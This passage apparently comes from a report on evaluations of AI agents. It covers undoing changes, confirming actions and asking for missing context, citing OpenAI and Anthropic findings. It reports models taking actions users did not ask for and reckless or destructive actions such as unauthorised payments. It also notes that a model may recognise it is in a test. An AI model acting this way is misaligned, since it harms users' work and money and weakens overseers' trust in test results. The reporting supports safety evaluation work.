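| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

GPT-5.3-Codex did better than its predecessor on the first test, which resembles its new training, but worse on the other two. Scores on those two rose once OpenAI trained directly on undoing changes. As in EffectWorld, the improvement was limited to situations similar to those in the training data. The tests are deliberately hard, so GPT-5.5's score of 0.57 doesn't mean that it loses users' work in 43% of ordinary tasks.

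These models are much better at confirming actions than the small ones. When operating a computer, GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 for confirming financial transactions and 0.94 for confirming actions in general. OpenAI puts the confirmation policy in the system message, so the scores measure how well the model follows a stated rule. Asking for missing information is a different skill, and in health conversations OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2 and did worse when information might be missing.

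Newer models haven't improved steadily. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user had not asked for, though it still rarely did. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra was also significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised payments, in realistic office and browsing tests. OpenAI warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings, partly because the model may recognise that it is in a test. In Li's experiments, Astra still repeated some delayed writes.
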